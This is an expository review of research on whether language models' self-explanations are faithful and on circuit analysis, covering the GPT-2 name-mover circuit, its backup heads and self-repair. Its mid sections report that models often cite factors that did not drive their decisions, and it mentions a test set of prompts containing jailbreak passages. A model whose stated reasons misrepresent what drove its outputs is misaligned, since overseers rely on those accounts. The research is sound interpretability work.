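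Balkır and colleagues chose fluent replacements for the same reason, but a good generator can put back the word the experimenter removed, which makes predictable words look unimportant. They cite a finding that BERT correctly predicts a hidden word about half the time. Similarly, in the experiment on smiling faces, when Bharti and colleagues removed the mouth and had a generator redraw it, the generator drew another smile based on the dimples and eyes. Training the generator on harmless posts alone guards against this, but it works only for a task with an obvious neutral class.

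The choice of replacement affects the numbers, as *ICE* (2026) also found when it compared deletion with realistic text. When Balkır and colleagues repeated their experiment with blank markers, the sufficiency scores hardly changed but the necessity scores fell, in one case from 0.54 to 0.19. The broad differences between classifiers remained. Their best evidence against the objection is that the scores predicted false-alarm rates, which were measured on complete, ordinary sentences. Scores that depended mainly on strange inputs would be unlikely to predict those rates.

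## Whether the factors a language model cites are the ones that moved its decision

Explaining a classifier's output usually takes separate software, but a language model will explain its own decision when asked. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, tested whether the factors cited in such explanations are the ones that influenced the decision. They asked models for a decision and the three factors that most influenced it, then altered the input to see which factors affected the decision.

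Four of the eight models are GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning effort, so GPT-5.4 accounts for half of every average. The other four are Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Choosing advisors and rating prompts

For one task, Pawar and colleagues invented 100 client profiles, each with 18 features such as age, financial goals and investible assets. The model matched each client with one of 13 financial advisors. For the other, the model rated the risk of 100 prompts from 1 (benign) to 5 (critical). Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages drawn from eight categories, including profanity, requests for illegal advice, and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules).

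A factor's necessity score is the share of three runs in which the decision differed from the original after only that factor was changed. The change was either moving a client's feature to the opposite end of its scale or deleting the risky passage from the prompt. A factor's sufficiency score is the share of three runs that gave the original decision when that factor was kept and the other 17 client features were marked as unknown, or the other risky passages were deleted. The list of advisors and the ordinary request stayed in place in both tests.

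The models had to choose factors from a fixed list of names. When they could use their own words, repeating the same advisor question changed 93% of the top-three positions, partly because of paraphrasing. With fixed names, 24% still changed. No set of scores could agree perfectly with rankings that vary this much.

### How often the top three were the top three

| | Advisors: necessity | Advisors: sufficiency | Prompts: necessity | Prompts: sufficiency |
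|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between the cited order and the scores | 0.349 | 0.354 | 0.431 | 0.580 |
| Responses in which an uncited factor outscored a cited one | 57.6% | 58.1% | 25.8% | 8.9% |

A rank correlation is 1 when two orders match and −1 when one reverses the other, and random orders average 0. With three factors and no ties, swapping two adjacent factors gives 0.5. The models' rankings were better than chance but mostly worse, on average, than a ranking with one such swap. Correlations ranged from 0.014 for Haiku 4.5 (necessity, prompts) to 0.755 for Gemini 3.5 Flash (sufficiency, prompts).

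The second row compares the highest-scoring uncited factor with the lowest-scoring cited one. An advisor response leaves 15 factors uncited, while a prompt usually has at most one uncited risky passage, so the gap between the tasks is weak evidence of which task's explanations were better.

Chance could also explain much of the advisor figure. Suppose that changing the weakest cited factor alters the choice of advisor in 60% of runs, and changing any one of the 15 others alters it in 30%. The cited factor is twice as strong as any of the others, but with three independent runs per factor, at least one of them would appear stronger about 49% of the time. The real runs were probably less random than this, because the experimenters used the setting that makes outputs most repeatable. Even so, three runs are too few to show that a model overlooked a stronger factor in a particular case.

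The models do better when whole sets of factors are compared. In the advisor task, the three cited factors had an average necessity of 0.584, compared with 0.561 for the three highest-scoring uncited factors, which were chosen after the scores were known. For sufficiency, the averages were 0.264 and 0.261. The models generally cited strong factors, though often not the three strongest.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, reached a similar result by another method. The language models they tested chose between two options, such as two drugs, that differed on four attributes. A simple statistical model fitted to past choices predicted 80.4% of new ones. The attribute it identified as decisive was the one the language model named in 61.0% of cases. Many mismatches were near-ties. When they tested mismatches directly, removing the attribute inferred from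 behaviour changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the language model had named.

Models seem to have some information about their own priorities. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o to make choices according to random weights that never appeared in the training text. The weights it then reported correlated at 0.54 with those it used, and further training in self-description raised this to 0.74. The untrained model's guesses correlated at only 0.10, so common-sense guessing can't explain the result.

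### Why jailbreak attempts came first

Across the 18 client features, how often models cited a feature correlated closely with its average necessity (0.903) and sufficiency (0.808). Across the eight risk categories, the correlations were only 0.690 and 0.500. Jailbreak attempts were the category models cited most often when present, but harmful requests had the highest necessity and sufficiency, followed by requests for illegal advice.

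Pawar and colleagues suggest that the explanations favour categories that seem more critical or that describe the prompt as a whole. The design of the test may also have contributed. A jailbreak attempt is dangerous mainly because of what it tries to obtain. When it accompanies an ordinary request, it may not produce the original high rating, which lowers its sufficiency. When it accompanies a harmful request, the rating may already be near the maximum without it, which lowers its necessity. A model could reasonably call the jailbreak attempt the most alarming part of the prompt even if another part had more effect on the rating.

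### One ranking for two standards

The instructions told models to consider both necessity (whether the outcome would change if a feature were different) and sufficiency (whether the feature alone would determine the outcome), then give a single ranking. But the three factors often ranked differently on the two scores. The correlation between the scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.35 across models in the advisor task, and from 0.38 to 0.87 for prompts. A ranking that matched one score well would often have matched the other badly. Sonnet 5's advisor rankings, for example, had a correlation of 0.571 with necessity but only 0.273 with sufficiency.

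More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose factors but did not steadily improve their order:

| GPT-5.4 reasoning effort | None | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisors: responses omitting a more sufficient factor | 76% | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| Prompts: responses omitting a more sufficient factor | 25% | 12% | 9% | 3% |
| Advisors: correlation of order with necessity | 0.194 | 0.428 | 0.452 | 0.353 |
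| Advisors: correlation of order with sufficiency | 0.288 | 0.515 | 0.450 | 0.498 |
| Prompts: correlation of order with necessity | 0.414 | 0.429 | 0.475 | 0.356 |
| Prompts: correlation of order with sufficiency | 0.524 | 0.589 | 0.637 | 0.480 |

In the prompt task, high effort gave the fewest omissions and also the worst ordering.

### Opposite, blank or similar

Pawar and colleagues tested Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 to measure how much a factor's necessity score depends on what replaces its value. In the advisor task, the factors cited first, second and third had average necessity scores of 0.615, 0.438 and 0.322 when an opposite value replaced the original. Marking the value as unknown instead lowered the scores to 0.531, 0.335 and 0.254 but did not change their order.

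Using similar replacement values changed the results more. The risk that models cited first in a prompt had a necessity of 0.706 when a passage from a different risk category replaced the original, but 0.311 when the replacement came from the same category. With same-category replacements, the factors cited second and third scored 0.331 and 0.307, so the order in which models cited factors no longer predicted their necessity.

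If a rating depends on the presence of a jailbreak attempt, replacing one attempt with another should not change it. Yet the rating changed in about three runs out of ten (0.311). Some passages may be more severe than others in their category, or the rating may drift by a point between runs, which is enough to count as a change. The necessity formula does not correct for this drift, so part of every score may be noise. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that removing a comma can change a model's output, and argues that tests of explanations should allow for this.

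Keep-only tests have the same weakness. *ICE* kept only the 20% of words that an explanation ranked highest, and counted how often they preserved the prediction better than random sets of the same size. For one method, model and task, the explanation beat 86.4% of the random sets when the test deleted the remaining words, but only 42.6%, worse than chance, when the test replaced them with words from other texts. On long film reviews, explanations usually scored higher with replacement than with deletion. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, prove that whether an explanation is sufficient can depend on the distribution of alternative inputs. They propose having the model write alternative inputs that fit its explanation. By that test, explanations were generally insufficient, and larger or more accurate models did only slightly better, if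 at all.

Replacing a factor in two different ways can also reveal two different influences. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, gave older models a story about a rich man and a low-income man at a bake sale, in which the low-income man asks for help, and asked who was incompetent. The models almost always declined to choose. When the researchers removed any mention of wealth, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o often picked the man who had asked for help, so the mention of wealth had apparently made them cautious. When the researchers instead swapped the men's wealth, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to pick the man asking for help, who was now rich, which suggests bias. The explanations from both GPT models almost never mentioned wealth.

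Standard explanation methods also depend on a set of alternative cases, called a neighbourhood. In *On the Impact of Neighbourhood Sampling to Satisfy Sufficiency and Necessity Criteria*, Pawar, Beder and colleagues (2024) varied the neighbourhood for SHAP, LIME and a counterfactual method on three medical datasets. On the heart disease data, SHAP's ranking of features had a correlation of 0.62 with sufficiency when the neighbourhood held only cases the classifier had put in the opposite class, and 0.21 when it held only cases from the same class. The correlations with necessity were almost identical, at 0.61 and 0.20. LIME did best with an even mix of the two classes.

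Part of the gain for sufficiency came from the design of the 2024 experiment, which measured sufficiency on nearby cases from the opposite class. It gave those cases the patient's value for one feature and counted how many changed class. This overlap with the opposite-class neighbourhood can't explain the whole result, because the experiment measured necessity on cases from the same class and the opposite-class neighbourhood still agreed best with that measure. The sufficiency measure resembles Pearl's probability of sufficiency more than a keep-only test, so the 2024 and 2026 scores measure different things although they share a name. The classifier was linear, and the method assumed that each feature could vary independently of the others.

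### What single changes miss

Redundancy lowers these necessity scores too. If a prompt contains a harmful request and a request for illegal advice, and either alone is enough for a rating of 5, both score zero, and a model that cites them appears to be wrong. In the advisor task, net worth and investible assets could easily be redundant in this way.

Comparing the sets does not solve this, because the comparison averages the scores of individual factors. Testing the three cited factors as a group would have required two more inputs per response, one that changed all three together and one that kept only those three.

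Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also object to changing one factor at a time, because it misses how factors combine. They used pairs of records, mostly from real datasets, that differed in at most two features. Five other models predicted a model's answer for the second record, with and without seeing its explanation of its answer for the first. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs, the explanations eliminated between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but made it swerve when the experimenters swapped the sexes of the two groups.

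The models' own explanations were also more useful than explanations written by other models, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence of self-knowledge. But in *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, and found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did no better than other models trained on the same data.

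The client profiles and risky prompts were synthetic, and their designers knew every factor in advance. Real inputs are rarely divided into 18 named fields. Karvonen and colleagues investigated unexpected behaviour in realistic conversations and found causes that a fixed list would probably omit. For example, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a short computer function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

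Because all these tests change only the input, they cannot distinguish redundancy from a backup mechanism.

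## The GPT-2 circuit that kept working after its main parts were removed

An investigator has to change parts inside the model to tell redundancy from a backup mechanism. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) did this with GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model OpenAI released in 2019. They tried to find every part the model uses for one simple task. When they removed the parts that produced the answer, the model still gave the answer.

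The task, called indirect object identification, is to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right word is "Mary", the name that appears only once. A language model gives every possible next word a score called a logit, with higher logits meaning higher probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated name. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the repeated one.

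### From the repeated name to the answer

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. An attention head is a unit that carries information from earlier words to the current one, and it is said to attend to the words it gives the most weight. No other part of the network moves information between words, so Wang and colleagues looked for their circuit among the heads and left everything else running as normal. They worked backwards from the output and found three main groups, listed here in the order in which they act:

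1. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before, and where.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) act at the last word of the prompt. They pick up this record and use it to reduce the attention that the next group pays to "John".
3. Name movers also act at the last word. They attend to the names in the sentence and copy whichever name they attend to into the output, which is now mostly "Mary".

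Two smaller groups, previous-token heads and induction heads, detect the repeated name in another way. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the logit of the names they attend to and so work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model's prediction less confident, which would reduce the training loss when the model is wrong.

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found all the same kinds of heads in GPT-2 medium, a larger model, and 25 of the 32 most important heads were also important when the model had to name the colour of an object. Unlike the negative heads in the smaller model, the one in GPT-2 medium attends only to the repeated name, so it lowers the logit of the wrong answer. It contributed more to the logit difference than any other head.

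The account can also be tested without altering the network. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, it should do worse when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the share was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit, but the result is good evidence that the model relies on detecting duplicates.

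### Removing all three name movers

Wang and colleagues found the name movers using path patching. They gave one head the output it would have had on a sentence with three different names, held all the other heads at their values from the original run, and measured the change in the logit difference. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. This is a but-for test that holds part of what actually happened fixed, much like the second clause of Halpern's 2015 definition of a cause.

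Every group contained several heads that did similar work, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any. They removed all three name movers at once, this time letting activations in the rest of the network change in response. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only about 5%.

Other heads had taken over. Wang and colleagues picked out eight of them, using a cut-off they describe as arbitrary, and called them backup name movers. Four behave much like the name movers, two copy both names equally, and two respond mainly to the repeated name. The model also recovered partly because both negative name movers worked against the right answer less than before, and one began to support it.

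An ordinary removal test would have made the three name movers look almost unnecessary, even as a group. They looked important only when the other heads could not respond to their removal. Here the backups hid the importance of the main components, contrary to Mueller's suggestion.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the model's backup heads, which nobody had designed, came from dropout, a training technique that switches off units at random and so favors networks that can work without any one of them. However, in an online discussion of *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, commenters mention in passing that GPT-Neo also has backup heads, though they understood it to have been trained without dropout. Researchers have since found similar compensation, known as self-repair, in other models.

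### Three criteria for a circuit

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. To run it alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences that followed the same template but had three different names. This keeps the grammar of the sentence but removes the information that a name occurred twice. An average over sentences from the task itself would have kept that information, because they all repeat a name.

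They then judged the circuit by three criteria. Write M for the whole model, C for the circuit, F for the average logit difference, and C \ K for what is left of C after the removal of a set of heads K:

- Faithfulness: | F(M) − F(C) | should be small.
- Completeness: | F(C \ K) − F(M \ K) | should be small for every set K of heads in C.
- Minimality: for every head v in C, there should be some set K of other heads in C for which | F(C \ (K and v)) − F(C \ K) | is large.

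Faithfulness is a keep-only test. The circuit alone scored about 3.10, or 87% of the model's 3.56. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit with half as many heads, which left out all the backup and negative name movers. Its score was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's, so the keep-only test did not reveal that anything was missing.

Completeness is meant to catch such omissions. Wang and colleagues explain it with a model that runs two identical circuits, C1 and C2, side by side and succeeds if either one works. Success scores 1 and failure scores 0. An explanation containing only C1 scores 1, the same as the model, so it is perfectly faithful. If an investigator removes C1 from both the model and the explanation, the model still scores 1 because it has C2, but the explanation has nothing left and scores 0. The difference of 1 shows that the explanation was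 incomplete. An explanation that includes both circuits matches the model whatever the investigator removes.

The same example shows why a minimality test has to remove other parts first. If the explanation contains both circuits, removing any single part doesn't change the score, because the circuits are redundant. But once C2 is removed, removing any part of C1 lowers the score from 1 to 0.

Testing completeness in full would mean trying all of the roughly 67 million subsets of the circuit's 26 heads, so Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. They removed random sets, removed whole groups such as all the name movers, and ran a greedy search that added one head at a time to make the mismatch between circuit and model as large as possible. The circuit stayed close to the model under the random and group removals, while the simpler circuit did badly on both tests.

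The greedy search found sets of heads with a mismatch of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original score. A mismatch that large could arise if removing a set hardly affected the whole model but left the circuit unable to do the task. The circuit failed this test, the hardest one, and the simpler circuit failed it by a similar amount. The 13 extra heads made the explanation more robust to ordinary removals but not to the worst ones.

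The failures don't show what the circuit is missing. One of the sets contains two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret sets that mixed different types of heads like this.

All 26 heads passed the minimality test, though some barely did. With three of the four S-inhibition heads removed, the circuit scored 1.01, and removing the last one lowered this to 0.24, a drop equal to 22% of the model's score. For two of the backup heads, the largest change that Wang and colleagues report is from 0.45 to 0.41, about 1% of the model's score, and they had to remove all the name movers and negative heads first. The test also measures only the size of a change, not its direction. With two name movers removed, the circuit scored 1.91, and removing the third raised this to 2.11, which counts in favour of including the third even though the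 circuit did better without it.

### Whether idle parts belong in the explanation

Wang and colleagues define a complete circuit in words as one that contains all the parts the model uses for the task. They want an explanation to include both C1 and C2 because the model uses both. This is a case of redundancy. Suppose instead that C2 is a backup, which does nothing until C1 fails. C1 then contains everything the intact model uses, so it is complete by the verbal definition. But removing C1 produces the same mismatch as before, so C1 is incomplete by the formula. The formula doesn't distinguish redundancy from backup, but the argument for including C2 applies only to redundancy.

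Someone who wants to know why the model wrote "Mary" on a particular occasion has reason to leave out the idle heads. They did not contribute to the decision, like the second lender's unused check on income and history. The name movers produced "Mary", and what other heads would have done without them concerns a different run.

An engineer who wants to change the model needs an explanation that includes the backup heads, even though they are idle in the intact run. If the engineer deleted the name movers to stop the model from copying names, an explanation without the backups would predict a collapse, but the actual drop would be 5%. The completeness formula tests this kind of prediction. A circuit without the backups can still explain the intact run well, but it can't reliably predict the effect of a deletion.

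This argument assumes that the backup heads really were idle, which is only roughly true. Path patching on the intact model had already shown that some of the heads that took over had a slight positive effect. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that heads of this kind are at work all the time, pushing against the main ones. Instead of deleting the main part, they vary the strength of its signal, λ, from 1 (intact) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), and measure another part's contribution to the answer at each strength. They find that it follows a straight line:

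contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the part contributes independently of the main signal, and γ is its response to that signal. A true backup would stay at its resting level until the main signal became weak, and then rise. A part with a negative γ, which Ahmad and colleagues call a counterweight, changes steadily from the moment the signal starts to weaken. Of the ten heads their intervention could reach in the GPT-2 circuit, seven followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. On this view, removing the name movers releases heads that their signal had been suppressing, rather than switching anything on.

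If that is right, most of these heads belong in a complete explanation even by the stricter standard, since they affected the intact run. But a negative γ doesn't prove that a head opposed the answer. In the intact model λ is 1, so a head contributes own + γ, which is positive whenever "own" is larger than the size of γ. A head with a negative γ and a positive total would have helped a little before the removal and more after it, which fits what Wang and colleagues saw in some of the backups. Three of the ten heads did not follow the line at all, so some of those three may still be backups in the original sense.

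### How the 87% depends on the method

Later researchers re-examined the faithfulness score. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, ran the same circuit through several reasonable versions of the same test and got very different results:

| Change to the original method | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Cut the connections outside the circuit instead of replacing whole heads | Much higher |
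| Use values from one other sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Ignore the word positions at which each head acts | Lower |
| Average over more sentences | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections, so cutting connections at the specified word positions matches their claim most closely. The typical score with this method was well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

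A two-sentence example shows the arithmetic behind the last row of the table. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on the first sentence and 0.5 on the second, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. The circuit's average is 89% of the model's, but its percentages on the two sentences are 75% and 200%, which average about 138%. The real scores also varied widely between sentences, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so an average of 87% can hide many sentences on which the circuit does much better or much worse than the model. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should also match the model on individual sentences.

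Some of these differences arise because the ablation methods test different things. Replacing a head's output with zero also destroys the information that the next word should be a name, so a circuit that passes this test has to include the heads that supply it. Replacing the output with an average over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose between names. Miller and colleagues conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". They demonstrate this with a tiny network compiled from known code. One of its connections carries only the positions of the words, which are the same for every input. This connection belongs in the circuit if the ablation uses zeros, but not if the replacement values come from another input.

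The size of the circuit also depends on the test. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads in GPT-2 small on 2,048 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair repeated different names, so they had different answers. For each subset, they replaced the heads' outputs with those from the other prompt and checked whether the model switched to the other prompt's answer. Replacing the outputs of three of the four S-inhibition heads was enough to make it switch more than 90% of the time.

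Those three heads can determine which name the model chooses, but they can't produce the name by themselves. In this test the name movers and everything else keep running, while Wang and colleagues' test removes everything outside the circuit. Both results are about sufficiency, and neither 3 nor 26 is the true size of the circuit. The number of heads can also depend on chance, as He and colleagues found. Among ten training runs of another language model that differed only in their random seed, one carried the answer to a task in a single head, with 99% accuracy, and another in five heads, with 97%.

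### Comparing the circuit with random ones

A score of 87% is hard to interpret without knowing what an arbitrary part of the network would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for six published circuits, including this one, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They built random circuits by adding random paths from input to output until the circuit reached a chosen size. The GPT-2 circuit matched the model significantly better than random circuits did, even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's connections. Removing the GPT-2 circuit also did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size.

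However, the circuit failed three stricter tests. The first, for equivalence, checked whether the circuit and the model were equally good. If they were, each should beat the other on about half of the sentences, and Shi and colleagues accepted anything between 40% and 60%. The circuit beat the model on only 24%. The other three circuits that researchers had found in trained models did worse, with 3% to 10%.

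The circuit also failed a test for unnecessary connections. Shi and colleagues added random paths to it, measured the effect of removing a connection from one of these paths, and used the results as a standard for connections that don't matter. Some of the circuit's own connections mattered no more than the random ones, and about 20% of the circuit's connections could be removed with little effect on faithfulness. This is consistent with the earlier finding that all 26 heads passed the minimality test, because Wang and colleagues could remove other heads before testing each one. A connection that duplicates another therefore looks necessary in their test but unnecessary in Shi and colleagues' test. Removing further connections sometimes made the circuit more faithful and sometimes less, which Shi and colleagues attribute to complications such as the negative name movers.

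When they removed components by replacing activations with values from a sentence with other names, removing the entire model did less damage than removing only the circuit. This did not happen when they used zeros instead. They conclude that the damage done by removing a circuit is not enough to judge it, partly because the damage is sensitive to incidental features of the replacement data.

The remaining test, for independence, bears most directly on completeness. If the circuit contains everything relevant to the task, then the rest of the network, running without it, should score no better on sentences where the full model scores well than on those where it scores poorly. Shi and colleagues found that the two sets of scores were still related (p = 0.01). The relationship could be slight, since the test detects whether a dependence exists, not how strong it is. But like the greedy search,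 the result indicates that some of the information GPT-2 small uses to choose between the names lies outside the 26 heads.

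## How later layers compensate when a part is removed

A larger model doing a different task shows a recovery similar to GPT-2 small's after losing its name movers. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied Chinchilla 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, as it recalled facts. Removing one attention layer often made a later one contribute more to the answer. The paper named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Self-repair is the broader term for any change in later parts of a network that offsets the removal of an earlier part.

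### Direct and total effects

A transformer language model keeps a running total at each word position, stored as a list of numbers. Each layer reads the total and adds its output to it. Attention layers are made up of attention heads, and MLP layers process each position separately. After the last layer, the model rescales the total to a standard size (normalisation) and converts it into a score, called a logit, for every possible next word. Because the final total is a sum, an investigator can calculate how much each part added to a word's logit.

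McGrath and colleagues use this to separate two effects of changing a part. Write Y for the logit, z for the part's actual output, z′ for its replacement, and m for the values that all the other parts had in the intact run:

- direct effect = Y( part = z′, all others = m ) − Y( part = z )
- total effect = Y( part = z′ ) − Y( part = z )

Removing a part has a direct effect on the model's output, measured with everything else held fixed, and a total effect, which includes how later parts respond. An ordinary removal test replaces one part's output and runs the rest of the model as usual, so it measures the total effect.

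The repair is the difference between the effect that removing a part would have if nothing else changed and the effect it actually has. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which an attention head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next word. Without repair, removing the head would lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts have made up the other 0.3.

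McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a layer also deprives later layers of information. In most layers, the total effect was smaller.

### Regular in layers, noisy in heads

"The Hydra Effect" tested Chinchilla 7B on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. For each prompt, it ablated each layer in turn by replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts, then compared the direct effects of the later layers before and after the ablation. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

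The compensation was also very predictable at some depths. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit using the removed layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' response across prompts. This does not mean that later layers restored 92% of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda removed single heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They ran models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families on up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) and focused on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. For many heads in the later layers, the parts of the model that came after the removed head made up for its lost effect, but only partly on average.

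The repair varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. It could be close to zero on one token and larger than the head's direct effect on another, in which case removing the head improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of the effect had no clear relation to the damage from removal. A head's average repair is therefore a poor guide to what happened in a single decision.

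### Four ways to make up a loss

Sometimes a later attention layer compensates for a removed one. In one of the Chinchilla examples, removing attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20 but hardly changed the contributions of the other attention layers.

Later parts can also compensate by erasing less. Many late MLP layers lower the logit of the word that currently has the highest logit. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later part, responding to the head, subtracts 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In Chinchilla, this mechanism became more important with depth, and at layer 23 it accounted for almost all of the response. Rushing and Nanda traced much of this mechanism to a few neurons, the individual units of an MLP layer. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 often compensated for at least a tenth of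 a removed head's direct effect, though in another model the neurons responsible differed from prompt to prompt.

The normalisation step compensates without any later part responding to the loss. Removing a head usually makes the running total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the removal, the change in the logit is

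(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 10, the ratio is 1.02 and the removed head's direct effect was 0.5, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% rescaling therefore offsets 0.19 of the 0.5 lost.

Rushing and Nanda estimate the contribution of normalisation at around 30%. They calculated this figure as a share of the removed head's direct effect, but elsewhere they call it a share of the repair. In the example with a direct effect of 0.5 and a repair of 0.3, 30% of the direct effect would be 0.15, which is half of the repair. They limited the figure for each token to between 0 and 100% because the raw ratios were too extreme to average, and they advise treating the result as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement.

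Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, found a fourth mechanism inside the attention heads. A head divides its attention among earlier words using weights that must add up to 1. Suppose three words carry the values 1, 1 and 0, and the head gives them weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so its output is 1. If an experimenter blocks its attention to the first word, all the weight moves to the second and the output is still 1. The output changes only if the experimenter blocks attention to both words. Edin and colleagues found cases like this in every input they examined, with an average of between 65 and 1,200 per input, depending on the model and dataset.

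This is redundancy rather than backup, because both words supplied the same information in the intact run. Edin and colleagues argue that whether to remove one factor or several depends on the causal question, especially on whether the change of interest would affect several factors at once.

### Newer and larger models

Later studies have found compensation in several newer model families, but they disagree about its form, and the effect may be weaker in larger models. Ahmad and colleagues, who proposed the counterweight account of the GPT-2 heads, tested it by having Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. When the researchers varied the strength of those neurons' signal, 68 of 81 later units responded linearly, and 52 of the 68 moved against the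 signal. The clearest examples opposed the right verdict in the intact model, opposed it less as the signal weakened, and finally supported it. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The researchers chose the 81 units because the units' weights were linked to words such as "true" and "false", so the proportions may not hold for a whole network.

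Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer partly reversed what the layer before it had just written. This happened on ordinary text, with nothing removed. When they cancelled a layer's contribution, the next layer stopped opposing it and, especially early in the network, wrote something similar instead. They caution that such extreme changes put a model into states that never occur in normal use, and that the similar output may have a separate cause.

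The clearest evidence on size comes from Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. They used the same task as the GPT-2 study, choosing between two names, on six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. They ablated the heads that retrieve the right name and divided the repair into three parts:

loss at the output = direct loss − release − backup − normalisation

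Release is the drop in suppression from heads that normally lower the correct name's logit. Backup is the net change in the contributions of all the other heads and MLP layers.

For a direct loss of 0.5, the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, repaired about 0.55, so it favoured the right name slightly more than before. The largest, with 12 billion, repaired about 0.12. Most of the difference came from release, because the large model had less suppression to release. Its suppressing heads had been subtracting 0.2 from the margin between the two names, compared with about 1.1 in the small model. The trend also appeared in OPT, another family of models.

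The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters, and none of the models in these studies was recent by late 2026, so it is uncertain how much the largest current models compensate for removed parts. If the trend continues, removal tests will underestimate a part's importance less in large models than in small ones, at least for heads that retrieve names.

### A small removal effect does not mean an idle part

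Removing a part may change the output very little because the part did nothing, because it produced the whole effect and something replaced it, or because another part cancelled its effect in the intact run. McGrath and colleagues show this with a tiny model whose output is x + f, where x equals the input u.

| | Rule for f | Output with x | Output when x is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | f = −x | 0 | 0 |
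| Self-repair | f = 0 if x is intact, otherwise u | u | u |

In both rows, the total effect of removing x is zero and its direct effect is all of u. In the intact model, x produced the entire output under self-repair but made no net difference under erasure, because the other term cancelled it.

Neither a part's direct effect nor the effect of removing it is always the better measure of what the part contributed. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the output, but removing it lowers the output by only 0.2. The missing 0.3 may have come from a backup that was idle until the removal, in which case the direct effect of 0.5 is the fairer measure. But if another part had been subtracting 0.3 in response to the head, the head's net contribution was only 0.2, and the removal effect is the right measure. An investigator has to know the mechanism to choose between them. After ten retrieval heads were removed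 from GPT-2 XL, Gupta and colleagues attributed 0.51 of the 0.97 repaired to backup and 0.32 to release, in which other parts subtract less, so both mechanisms operated in the same model.

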